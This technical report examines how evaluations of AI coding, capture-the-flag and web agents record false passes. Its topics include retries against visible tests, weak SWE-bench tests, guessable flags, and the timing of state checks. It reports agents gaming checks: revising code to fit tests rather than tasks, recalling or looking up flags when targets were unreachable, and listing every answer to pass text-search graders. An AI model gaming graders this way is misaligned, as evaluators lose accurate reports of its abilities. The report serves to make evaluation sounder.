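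The extra tries also raise the chance of correct code on the hard task from 1% to 15%. But about 15 points of the 40-point rise in the average pass rate are false passes.

What counts as a try depends on how the task is graded. Under verdict-only grading, it is a submission. Under visible grading, it is any run of the tests, so twenty tries is a low estimate for an agent that works for an hour. Under single hidden grading, the agent may try many versions against its own tests, but only one is run against the grading tests. Suppose an agent makes up to twenty tries on the two tasks against visible tests, and a separate hidden set then rejects nine in ten of the wrong programs that passed and none of the correct ones. The share of passing programs that are wrong falls from 23% to 2.9%, which is lower than with a single try and no hidden set. This works only if the hidden tests cover cases that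 the visible tests miss. If neither set includes a tie between branches, the hidden tests won't catch the function that crashes on a tie.

In the model, every try has the same chances and tries are independent, but neither is quite true. Agents often repeat their mistakes, so extra tries matter less. Feedback can also raise *f* from one try to the next if the agent changes its code to fit the tests rather than the task.

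### Measured effects of refining code against tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often a patch that passes a test only after revision is still wrong. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote a patch, and then a test based only on the issue description and the original code. If the patch failed this test, the model revised the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then graded the patches on the benchmark's hidden tests.

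With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Revision produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of these (64%) failed the hidden tests, which raised the failure rate among all patches that passed the generated test to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 patches added by revision failed the hidden tests, and the overall rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. As in the two-task example, passes gained through revision were much less reliable than passes on the first attempt.

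Eight of Claude's 22 added passes were correct by the hidden tests, but one of these patches had already been correct before the revision. The revisions also broke two correct patches, because the model changed them to satisfy a faulty test. The net gain was five solved tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues then hid the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Claude gained 14 passes, 8 of them wrong, and GPT-4o gained 16, 11 of them wrong. These numbers are too small to tell whether hiding the test is better than showing it, but they show that hiding it doesn't remove the problem.

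In another experiment, the models could see the benchmark's own tests for the issue. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, 13 (5.8%) broke something covered by the project's older tests, as did 22 of 194 (11.3%) for GPT-4o. These rates are much lower than those with generated tests, so the quality of the visible tests matters a great deal. The grader caught the broken patches only because it also ran the older tests, so anyone who makes the grading tests visible should still keep some tests hidden.

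An evaluator who keeps every try can also treat a low pass rate as a warning that a passing solution may be wrong. In *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair*, a 2024 study of automatic bug repair, 30 of 210 repairs that passed the tests were wrong. When at least five of the ten repairs sampled for a bug passed, most were correct. The model above predicts this pattern. If half of the tries at a task pass, *q* is probably large, while a small *q* and a small *f* would produce a single pass after many failures. The pass rate gives no warning when the agent misreads the task the same way every time and its wrong solutions pass the tests.

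Repair tools had the same weakness long before language models. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a 2015 study of three early tools in which 92% to 98% of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. These tools generated many small changes to a program and tested each one, so *k* was very large and *q* was tiny. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two later tools in which wrong repairs that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting those tools consider more changes could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because they accepted an early repair that passed, and that repair was then more likely to be wrong.

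### Plain retrying and complex agents on HumanEval

If retrying alone raises a score, a complex agent has to do better than a simple loop that also retries. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, and the grader uses its own. Three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, run their code on the example tests. When a test fails, LDB debugs the program, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write comments on its mistake before trying again.

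The researchers compared them with three simple strategies. Retry asks the same model up to five times, stopping when its program passes the example tests. Warming does the same but gradually makes the model's output more random. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Approach | Accuracy | Cost for all 164 problems |
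|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation from cheaper models | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent's score at less than half the cost, while LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and scored lower. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can't identify progress, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise it. They recommend reporting cost next to accuracy, which also shows how much retrying went into a score.

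Escalation scored lower than a single answer from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the last model in its sequence. The researchers attribute this to programs from the cheaper models that passed the example tests but failed the grading tests. The loop stopped at these false passes, so the problem never reached the better model. Putting the model with the smallest *q* first saves money but makes these early stops more likely.

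These methods used only the example tests to decide when to stop retrying. This is single hidden grading, and the hidden tests could still expose their mistakes. The error that Kapoor and colleagues found was that the LATS developers had graded their agent on only part of HumanEval's tests, so some incorrect programs counted as correct. This added about three points to the agent's accuracy and explains a substantial part of the gap between the 94.4% that its developers reported and the 88.0% that Kapoor and colleagues measured.

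The results come from 2024 models and short problems, and the researchers acknowledge that debugging or reflection might help more on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. In the paper's journal version, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) add that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, beat GPT-4o even when GPT-4o used retries and reflection, and after accounting for the computing used.

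Coding systems relied on large numbers of tries before agents became common. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, generated many candidate programs and got credit if any of the ten it chose was correct. According to Kapoor and colleagues, its accuracy rose from almost zero without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The journal version of their paper lists *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues (2024), among later studies in which using more computation to answer raised accuracy.

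The ten-answer limit reduces false passes. Suppose a system can't solve a problem, but one in 10,000 of its wrong programs passes the hidden tests. Ten submissions would give it about a 0.1% chance of a false pass, while a million would make one practically certain. AlphaCode could generate a million programs without raising its chance of a false pass this much because it had to pick ten of them before the grader gave any verdict.

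### How many SWE-bench passes are wrong

The size of *f* depends on the tests, and developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own repairs, not to catch every possible wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method for strengthening these tests that addresses two weaknesses. Coverage gaps are parts of the affected code that the tests never run, such as the handling of ties in the branch function. Semantic blind spots are behaviors that the tests run but don't check properly, such as when a test checks only that the function returns one of the five names.

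*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues report that running all of the developers' tests, not just those in the files that the original repair had changed, exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. A second method compared each patch's behavior with that of the developers' repair on newly generated tests. It flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed.

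A patch can differ from the developers' repair and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. If the share judged wrong were the same across all 260 flagged patches, about 74 would be wrong. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be 31%. Eight of the 22 wrong patches failed because of faulty changes that went beyond the repair.

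SWE-ABS rejected more, with its strengthened tests failing 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If all of these rejections are right and an agent passes 60% of tasks with one try, its average *q* is about 48% and its average *f* is about 12%, six times the value of *f* in the two-task example.

But stronger tests can reject correct patches. Before this measurement, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests, but the 19.8% figure still depends on how well they did so.

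Faulty grading software also produces wrong verdicts. After the tests run, a program called a parser reads the results from a text log. According to Wu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2025) found errors in the parsers during an audit called UTBoost. Correcting these errors, without adding any tests, changed the verdicts on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two sets that share some tasks. UTBoost also generated new tests to fill gaps in the original ones.

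OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks because models had solved them inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had such tests. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, although the rate among the tasks OpenAI didn't review is unknown.

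Under verdict-only grading, an agent whose correct patch is wrongly rejected has to change it and retry, and the next version that passes may match an arbitrary detail of the developers' repair or be wrong. Weak tests can therefore make the published pass rate too high, while strict tests can make it too low. These errors affect different tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that they cancel out.

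Newer benchmarks have tried to reduce both errors. SWE-Bench Pro adds written requirements and interface details to each task so that agents don't have to guess them, but acknowledges that its tests can still reject valid alternatives. SWEPatchTest shows how hard it is to write better tests automatically. It checks whether a generated set of tests fails on the original code, passes on the developers' repair, and sorts a pool of other patches into correct and incorrect ones. The best configuration that Wu and colleagues cite passed the check on the developers' repair in 59% of tasks, but sorted the whole pool correctly in only 9%. The pool's labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so they may contain the same errors.

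### Grading only the final repository

An agent that works through a series of requests leaves a new version of the code after each one, and the evaluator has to choose which versions count. Suppose the agent breaks the totals when it adds a discount rule to the branch function for the third request. While working on the ninth request, it happens to rewrite that part of the code and fixes the totals. A grader that checks only the last version finds no error, although the firm had wrong totals in six versions.

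Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often this happens. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code left from the previous request. After each submission, the grader runs the hidden tests for every request so far but doesn't tell the agent the result. Each of the ten agents attempted every chain eight times.

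The main score, pass@1, is the probability that the code after the twentieth request passes all the hidden tests. The "1" refers to one run of the chain, not to the first submission, and in practice the score grades the last submission. The second score, strict pass@1, also requires that the code submitted for each request passed that request's tests at the time, and that no test that had passed failed later. An agent therefore can't raise its strict score by repairing everything at the end.

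| Model | pass@1 | Strict pass@1 | Final passes that had an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 30% |

The last column is the difference between the two scores divided by pass@1. Across all ten models, the average falls from 51% to just under 40%, so nearly a quarter of the chains that ended in a pass included an earlier failure. The order of the models also changes. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash on the final version but slightly behind it on the strict score, though the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of about ±6 points on each pass@1 figure.

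The strict scores follow closely from the rate of new mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents fail 3% to 6% of requests, and that this rate does not improve as a chain continues. At those rates, an agent would complete twenty requests in a row between 0.94²⁰ = 29% and 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time, close to the observed range of 28% to 56%. The final version scores higher because agents sometimes repair earlier damage, although they eventually repair only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. Agents also fail about twice as often when a request starts from broken code as when it starts from working code.

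Agents can run the project's own tests during this work and write more. Cuadron and Gupta find that agents submit a request once their own tests pass, but that these tests barely lower the chance of a mistake. When they asked models to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time.

They then changed the feedback so that, in one setting, the agent was told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model, but the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures with this message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

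Graders should use the final version if the user receives the code only when all the work is done. If people use the software while the agent is still working, the strict score better reflects their experience, because they encounter each failure before the agent can fix it in a later request.

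## Flag submissions in capture-the-flag tasks

Tests for code can miss a fault, but a flag check leaves little to miss. An agent that submits the secret string the task's author hid has, it seems, broken in. If the flag is long and random, this looks like the strongest outcome check there is. Sixteen random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) can form 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different strings. With three submissions, a guesser finds the right one with probability

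3 / 16¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or about one in six billion billion. A guesser that sent one string every second for a year would still have less than two chances in a trillion, so a submission limit adds almost nothing here.

However, many flags are less random than this, and an agent can obtain even a random one without attacking anything.

### Flags and sub-questions that can be guessed

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for school students. *Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, introduces the benchmark with sample flags that consist of a few readable words, with some letters swapped for digits, followed by eight hexadecimal characters. The words tend to refer to the exercise, so an agent that understands the topic might guess them, but the hexadecimal characters have 4.3 billion possible combinations.

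Without the random ending, the flag is much easier to guess. If an agent has guessed a twelve-letter phrase and each letter could be written in two ways, there are 4,096 possible spellings. The table compares this case with others, assuming the agent gets three submissions and a reply of "right" or "wrong" to each.

| What the agent must submit | Plausible answers | Chance of a lucky pass |
|---|---|---|
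| Random flag, 16 hexadecimal characters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Known words and 8 random hexadecimal characters | 4.3 billion | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| Known 12-letter phrase, two forms per letter | 4,096 | 0.07% |
| Random flag with two characters missing | 256 | 1.2% |
| Sub-question with ten plausible answers | 10 | 30% |

The fourth row describes an agent that recovers most of a flag from a damaged file. It would probably fail with three submissions, but it would pass 20% of the time with fifty and every time with 256. Even a long random flag therefore needs a submission limit if agents can recover part of it.

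The last row is the most serious. Some benchmarks split a challenge into guided sub-questions so that an agent can earn partial credit. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cybench does this. The answer to a sub-question is often short, such as a file name or the type of weakness. If a challenge has five sub-questions with ten plausible answers each, a guesser with three submissions per question answers 1.5 of them correctly on average and earns 30% of the partial credit, although its chance of finding the final flag is practically zero. Evaluators should calculate separate chance floors for partial credit and for the final flag.

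Al-Kaswan and colleagues avoid the problem by giving credit for actions instead of answers. Their benchmark, DeepRed, defines checkpoints for each of ten challenges, such as identifying a service or gaining a first foothold. A language model summarises the log of each run, and a second step judges which checkpoints the agent reached. The best of ten models reached 35% of checkpoints on average. Guessing earns no credit, but the checkpoints come from public write-ups that each follow a single solution path, so an agent that took another route could miss some.

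### What a known flag format gives away

Evaluators usually tell the agent what a flag looks like. In InterCode-CTF, the prompt gives the prefix "picoCTF" and the braces that follow it. This doesn't narrow down the characters inside the braces, but it lets the agent recognise a flag. An agent that finds a string in the right format on the target can be fairly sure it is the flag before submitting, so a competent agent seldom needs the grader to confirm its answer.

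The flag format also lets an agent search every file for the prefix. Some InterCode-CTF tasks are meant to teach this. In others, the search might find a flag left readable by mistake, so the agent would pass without using the skill the task should measure.

A grader can also use the flag format to reject malformed submissions without counting them. In one of the failed runs that Yang and colleagues print, GPT-4 found the password that unlocks the flag but submitted the password itself. The grader replied that this was incorrect, and GPT-4 later submitted it again. A message saying the answer lacked the required prefix might have helped it notice the mistake.

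### Searching the target or searching the checker

Trying many possibilities can be the skill under test. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect software, includes *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which describes 13 challenges from Google DeepMind. Four of them include hints that direct the agent to short lists of words to try as passwords. The simulated system responds to each wrong guess, as a real system would to an intruder. An agent that chooses its guesses well, or notices that the list is the wrong one, shows some of the ability the evaluation is meant to measure.

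Submitting a list of guesses to the grader doesn't demonstrate hacking skill, because real targets don't have a checker that confirms whether a string is the flag. The checker's replies can also lead an agent to keep guessing, as they did on the short-answer questions in UK AISI's high-budget study.

Hiding a long random flag behind the password is the simplest way to separate guessing the password from guessing the flag. The agent can then try as many passwords on the target as a real system would allow, but nothing it learns there helps it guess the flag unless it gets in. The two kinds of guessing are the same when the password is itself the flag, as in one of the four DeepMind challenges. If such a password were on a list of 1,000 words, an agent submitting the words in order to the grader would pass 0.3% of the time with three submissions and 5% with fifty.

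A bug like the one in 3CB briefly set the submission limit to the message limit, normally 50. It came with a new default agent adopted on 21 April 2026 and was corrected on 1 May, when the submission limit returned to the agent's own default of one. A second correction, on 5 May, concerned the challenge whose flag is a password. The prompt had asked for the password's "hash", a scrambled form in which systems often store passwords, but the grader checked for the plain password. An agent that took the wording literally could have done the work and still failed, and with a single submission it could not have tried again.

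If the secret has only a few possible values, a submission limit helps less than repeating the task with new secrets, as CryptanalysisBench does.

### Submission rules in InterCode-CTF and Cybench

The rules for these two benchmarks depend on who runs them and when. In the original InterCode-CTF experiments of 2023, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten turns per task and set no separate limit on submissions. Each submission used a turn, so an agent could submit up to ten flags. The grader responded to a wrong flag with "Submitted flag is incorrect. Keep trying!", and a correct flag ended the task.

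Later versions count submissions separately. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* says the benchmark's Inspect version allows three incorrect submissions and 50 messages by default. An older edition of Inspect Evals' *Cybench* gives the same submission limit but 30 messages. The newer edition, which records changes up to June 2026, no longer lists either limit among its settings. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) used the default settings of both benchmarks and reports three submissions for each, with no message limit for Cybench.

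| Version | Submissions | Other limit | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, original | No separate limit | 10 turns | 100 |
| InterCode-CTF, Inspect | 3 | 50 messages | 78 |
| Cybench, Inspect, older documentation | 3 | 30 messages | 40 |
| Cybench, Inspect, newer documentation | Not listed | Not listed | 39 |

Anyone comparing Cybench scores from different dates should look up the submission limit in each run's settings or logs instead of assuming it is three.

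A limit of three submissions is rarely too low. Honarvar and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on 16 Python challenges from the two benchmarks. They ran each configuration five times on the original and on each of 23 rewritten versions of every challenge, for a total of 24,960 runs. Of the failures, 97.9% came from the limit of 200,000 tokens, 1% from the message limit and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. A higher submission limit could have prevented only that last group of failures.

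The reply after a wrong submission and the way the grader compares strings both matter more than a limit of three submissions. Inspect scores each submission at once and lets the agent continue. According to UK AISI's documentation, the evaluator can replace the standard reply with one generated for each answer. If that reply marked every character of a 16-character hexadecimal flag right or wrong, the agent could work out the flag within 16 submissions. The capture-the-flag example in the same documentation grades by searching the submission for the flag, so an agent with 500 candidate strings could paste them all into one submission and pass if one of them was the flag. Requiring an exact match, after removing stray spaces, prevents this.

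### How agents obtained their flags

A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines this using the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. The challenges came from the benchmarks InterCode-CTF, Cybench, Hack The Box and CTFTiny. The models were among the strongest available, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and each attempt could cost up to $3.

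The CTF-ABACUS method orders each run's commands and outputs chronologically, then finds the flag's first appearance and the first action that genuinely attacked the target. Software can find where and when the flag first appeared, but a language model has to judge which action counts as the attack. If the flag appeared in the target's output after an attack, the solve counts as genuine. If it appeared there without one, the attack is undemonstrated. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. Human reviewers examined every flag that first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

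| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of 1,056 recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Executed an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| Derived it by reasoning, confirmed by human reviewers | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Although 27.1% of the solves lacked a demonstrated attack, that figure overstates the share of undeserved passes. An agent that works out the flag by reasoning from the material it was given has solved the task, even if it ran no program to do so. The better estimate is 16.2%. Of the solves in that 16.2%, 151 had a flag that was readable on the target without the intended attack, and in 17 the agent recalled the flag or looked it up. The reviewers judged only one of the 1,056 flags to be a lucky guess.

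Even the 16.2% figure depends on judgement, since a legitimate solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut, as Milner and colleagues acknowledge. Security researchers who reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated" ones. If the same rates of disagreement held for all the runs, about 50 genuine solves would be reclassified as undemonstrated and about 20 undemonstrated ones as genuine, raising the unsupported share to about 19%.

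The share varies by benchmark, from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Cybench also had the lowest rate of recovered flags, so passes on a hard benchmark aren't necessarily sound. When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures are probably percentage points of all attempts, because removing 27.1% of the passes would be a larger relative drop. The models' ranking also changed, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new orders.

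Removing a few faulty challenges wouldn't fix this. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some solves with an executed attack and some without, and only five exposed the flag to all six models. A quick check of the logs doesn't help much either, so an evaluator has to read what came before the flag. A detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag marked 28.2% of the solves with an executed attack and 29.0% of those without one.

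### Recall and lookup when the target is missing

Milner and colleagues describe two runs in detail. In the first, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program for an InterCode-CTF task. The download failed because the agent couldn't reach the host, and the local files it found were empty. The agent then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory, without running the program.

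In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of a Cybench web challenge. It found a write-up of the solution, including the flag, in the competition organisers' public code repository, then submitted that flag and passed.

In both runs, the target was unreachable, so the result should have been recorded as an evaluation error, but the outcome grader recorded a pass. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model its usual tools and submission limit but switching the target off, much as they would measure an informed floor in the branch task. Any flag it submits correctly must come from memory, an outside source, leftover files or luck. The test identifies the challenges that need new flags, and it takes little compute because a model that remembers nothing will usually give up early.

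Agents with network access can look up flags. Cybench's older documentation describes a default environment that could filter which websites the agent reached. In the newer documentation, the default environment has unrestricted access, which evaluators have to accept explicitly. DeepRed lets agents search the web but removes the flag and known write-ups from the results. Inspect's version of InterCode-CTF leaves out 22 tasks that need the internet, but that alone doesn't stop an agent with network access from looking up flags for the other 78.

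Milner and colleagues also cite CTFusion, a 2026 study in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags came from public solutions. Live challenges may be harder than reused ones, so the gap between them is weaker evidence that agents remembered solutions than the web search result is that they looked them up.

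The experiment by Honarvar and colleagues also tests recall, though they didn't design it to. They rewrote the challenges' code so that it looked different but behaved the same, which should leave the flags unchanged. A model that remembered a flag could still submit it. Models solved 98.0% of the original challenges but only 28.4% after a tool had heavily disguised the code. Three of the 16 challenges stayed easy because the agent only had to run the program. On the other 13, the pass rate must have been about 12%. Unless the disguise also kept models from recognising the challenges, recall can't explain most of their success on the originals.

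The most direct defence is to generate a new random flag for every run. A remembered or published flag then fails, and submitting one shows where it came from. Inspect Evals uses a more limited defence for the DeepMind challenges, keeping the real flags out of its public files so that they don't end up in training data. Changing a flag takes more work when it is inside an encrypted file or a compiled program, because the author has to rebuild the challenge each time. New flags also don't help with the 151 exposed flags, since an agent can read a new flag in plain view just as easily.

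### Untraceable solves in a student competition

Competitions with human contestants also need to check whether a correct flag came from solving the challenge. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied contests from 2023 to 2025 in which student teams solved capture-the-flag challenges with language models. Depending on the year and the track, a person could steer the model, or an agent had to work alone. Teams had to submit conversation logs or complete records of their agents' actions, and a challenge earned no score if the record didn't lead to the flag.

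The organisers found eight invalid submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025, and describe two patterns. In the first, the record shows correct intermediate calculations, but the last step prints a flag that someone had already written into the script. The record looks like a full solution until a reader notices that the calculations did not produce the flag. In the second, a person gave the agent key steps of the solution during a run that was supposed to be autonomous.

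Exact-match grading would have accepted these flags. In the main 2025 contest, a match couldn't have been good evidence of a solution, because the organisers supplied the correct flags with the challenges so that teams could verify their results. The judges could not tell whether a pre-written flag came from the organisers' file, a public write-up or a calculation that the team failed to record. They withheld credit without deciding which, and an evaluator of agents can do the same when a log shows the answer without the steps leading to it.

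### Reading three successes in ten runs

Evaluators of dangerous abilities often run each task several times and check whether any run succeeds. Google DeepMind ran each of its challenges ten times and counted a challenge as solved if at least one run succeeded. Under this rule, an agent that solves a challenge in 10% of its runs would get credit for it 65% of the time.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that a model had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. The observed rate is 30%, but ten runs leave a wide range of possible rates. One common way to calculate the range is Wilson's formula. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

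[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval is about 7% to 65%.

The width of the interval matters less for risk assessment than for assessing a product. Someone who can restart the agent after each failure, and can see when the attack has worked, needs about 26 runs for a 95% chance of success if the true rate is 11%, and four if it is 60%. A serious attacker could make either number of attempts, provided that failures against a real target don't prevent further ones. Even one success in ten would show that the model can carry out the attack in that environment. The interval covers only the variation between runs, not how well the simulated network represents a real one.

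A conclusion based on one success holds only if that success is genuine. If each run had a 5% chance of passing because the agent recalled or looked up the answer, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten runs passed this way. Evaluators have little reason to skip reading the logs of passing runs, since three passes mean only three logs.

Ten runs are much less useful for comparing models. If a second model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, its interval would be 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. Ten failures also would not show that a model can't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

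## Answers and state checks in web and computer-use tasks

Most tasks on websites or desktop computers have answers that are easier to guess than a long random flag. The agent may have to name a branch, open a page or change one setting, and the grader runs an answer check on its reply or a state check on the website, database or device.

WebArena, with 812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites, checks both text answers and state. For a text answer, the grader requires an exact match, looks for the correct text anywhere in the reply, or uses a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. For state, it compares the browser's final address with the expected one, or the contents of chosen page elements with the correct values. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of longer chores on the same sites, follows the same protocol.

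### Replies that list every answer

A grader that searches the reply for the correct branch will always pass a reply that lists all five, while a single guess would pass 20% of the time. Limiting the agent to one submission doesn't prevent this, because it can put all five guesses in one reply.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write a new web task, using the question of when Einstein was born as an example. The sample code ends the run after the first answer and passes any reply that contains "1879". A reply listing every year from 1800 to 1899 would pass, as would "not 1879".

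Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's matching errors inflate performance estimates by 5.2%, though their detailed discussion of the benchmark gives a range of 1.4% to 5.2%. An agent can pass the text search by copying much of a site's content into its reply, because the search ignores everything except the match. The language-model judge also makes mistakes. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted a reply that gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

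WebArena's grader also rejects correct work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the 23 from WebArena, five (21.7%) had completed the task, including one in which the agent correctly listed the book recommendations the task asked for. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%. If 21.7% of the recorded failures were wrong for an agent that scores 40%, those errors would lower its score by about 13 percentage points, more than the overestimate Zhu and colleagues found. The audit sampled only failures, so it can't show how many passes were false.

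### What the corrected versions changed

*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, reviewed the WebArena tasks by hand and corrected 71 of them. One correction changed the expected number of orders from 24 to 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed before. The paper also replaced text matching with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges, which can reject a reply that merely contains the right words. If each judge wrongly accepted a certain reply 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would accept it 5.8% of the time. But five copies of one model may misread a reply in the same way, and then the vote doesn't help.

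*WebArena Verified*, from the software company ServiceNow, removes the LLM judge. Its developers audited all 812 tasks and replaced the text search with comparisons suited to each type of data. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the task description now specifies the answer's format, so that an exact comparison doesn't fail an agent for its wording. The agent returns a structured reply with the operation it performed, a status code and any data it found. An agent that lists five branches when the correct answer is one of them should no longer pass.

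ServiceNow's *Evaluation* says that tasks involving navigation or changes to a site usually also require a check of the browser's network traffic, which can fail an agent for taking an unexpected route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create the forum post a task asks for without sending the browser request that the check looks for. Baya's developers therefore kept WebArena's original checks of text answers and page contents, and combined them with the corrected task descriptions and answers from WebArena Verified. As a result, two papers that cite WebArena Verified can grade the same post differently.

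People can also correct verdicts after the runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviews every failure on a smaller version of the benchmark. It changes a failure to a pass only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements and the grader rejected it for a documented reason, such as formatting. A claim that rests only on the agent's own memory doesn't count. The audit keeps both the raw and the corrected scores, which matters because it rechecks only failures, so the corrected score can rise but not fall. To estimate the error in both directions, reviewers would also need to check a sample of passes by the same rules.

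### Checking for success after every action

The timing of a state check can matter as much as what it inspects. Suppose the task is to open the web page of the best-selling branch, and the agent opens the five branch pages one after another. If the grader checks the state only after the agent stops, the agent must stop on the correct page to pass, and it has a 20% chance of doing so by guessing. If the grader checks after every action and ends the run at the first match, the agent always passes, even if it doesn't know which page is correct or notice that it has opened it. The agent needs no message from the grader, because the run ends automatically when it reaches the correct page.

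The same applies to changes. Suppose a run allows *B* actions and each try takes *a* of them. An agent that never repeats a try can test *B*/*a* settings, rounded down, so with *N* equally likely settings it passes with probability

(*B*/*a*)/*N*,

up to a maximum of 100%. The table assumes 30 actions, the limit that De Chezelles and colleagues list for WebArena, and two actions per try, one to change a field and one to save.

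| Setting the agent must choose | Possible settings | Check once at the end | Check after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branch | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| A branch and a weekday | 35 | 2.9% | 43% |
| A branch and a day of the year | 1,825 | 0.05% | 0.8% |

Ending the run at the first match saves computation and suits agents that a person supervises, because that person would stop the agent when the right page appeared. An unattended agent has no one to stop it, so to measure unattended performance, the grader should wait until the agent declares that it has finished.

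Designers disagree about how much that declaration should count. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated physical environments, measures whether an agent reaches the goal separately from whether it reports doing so. An agent that runs out of steps without reporting fails, even if it has reached the goal. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) grades the final state once, however the run ended, so an agent that finishes the work but never announces it still passes. Under both rules, an agent that reaches the right state but ends in a wrong one fails.

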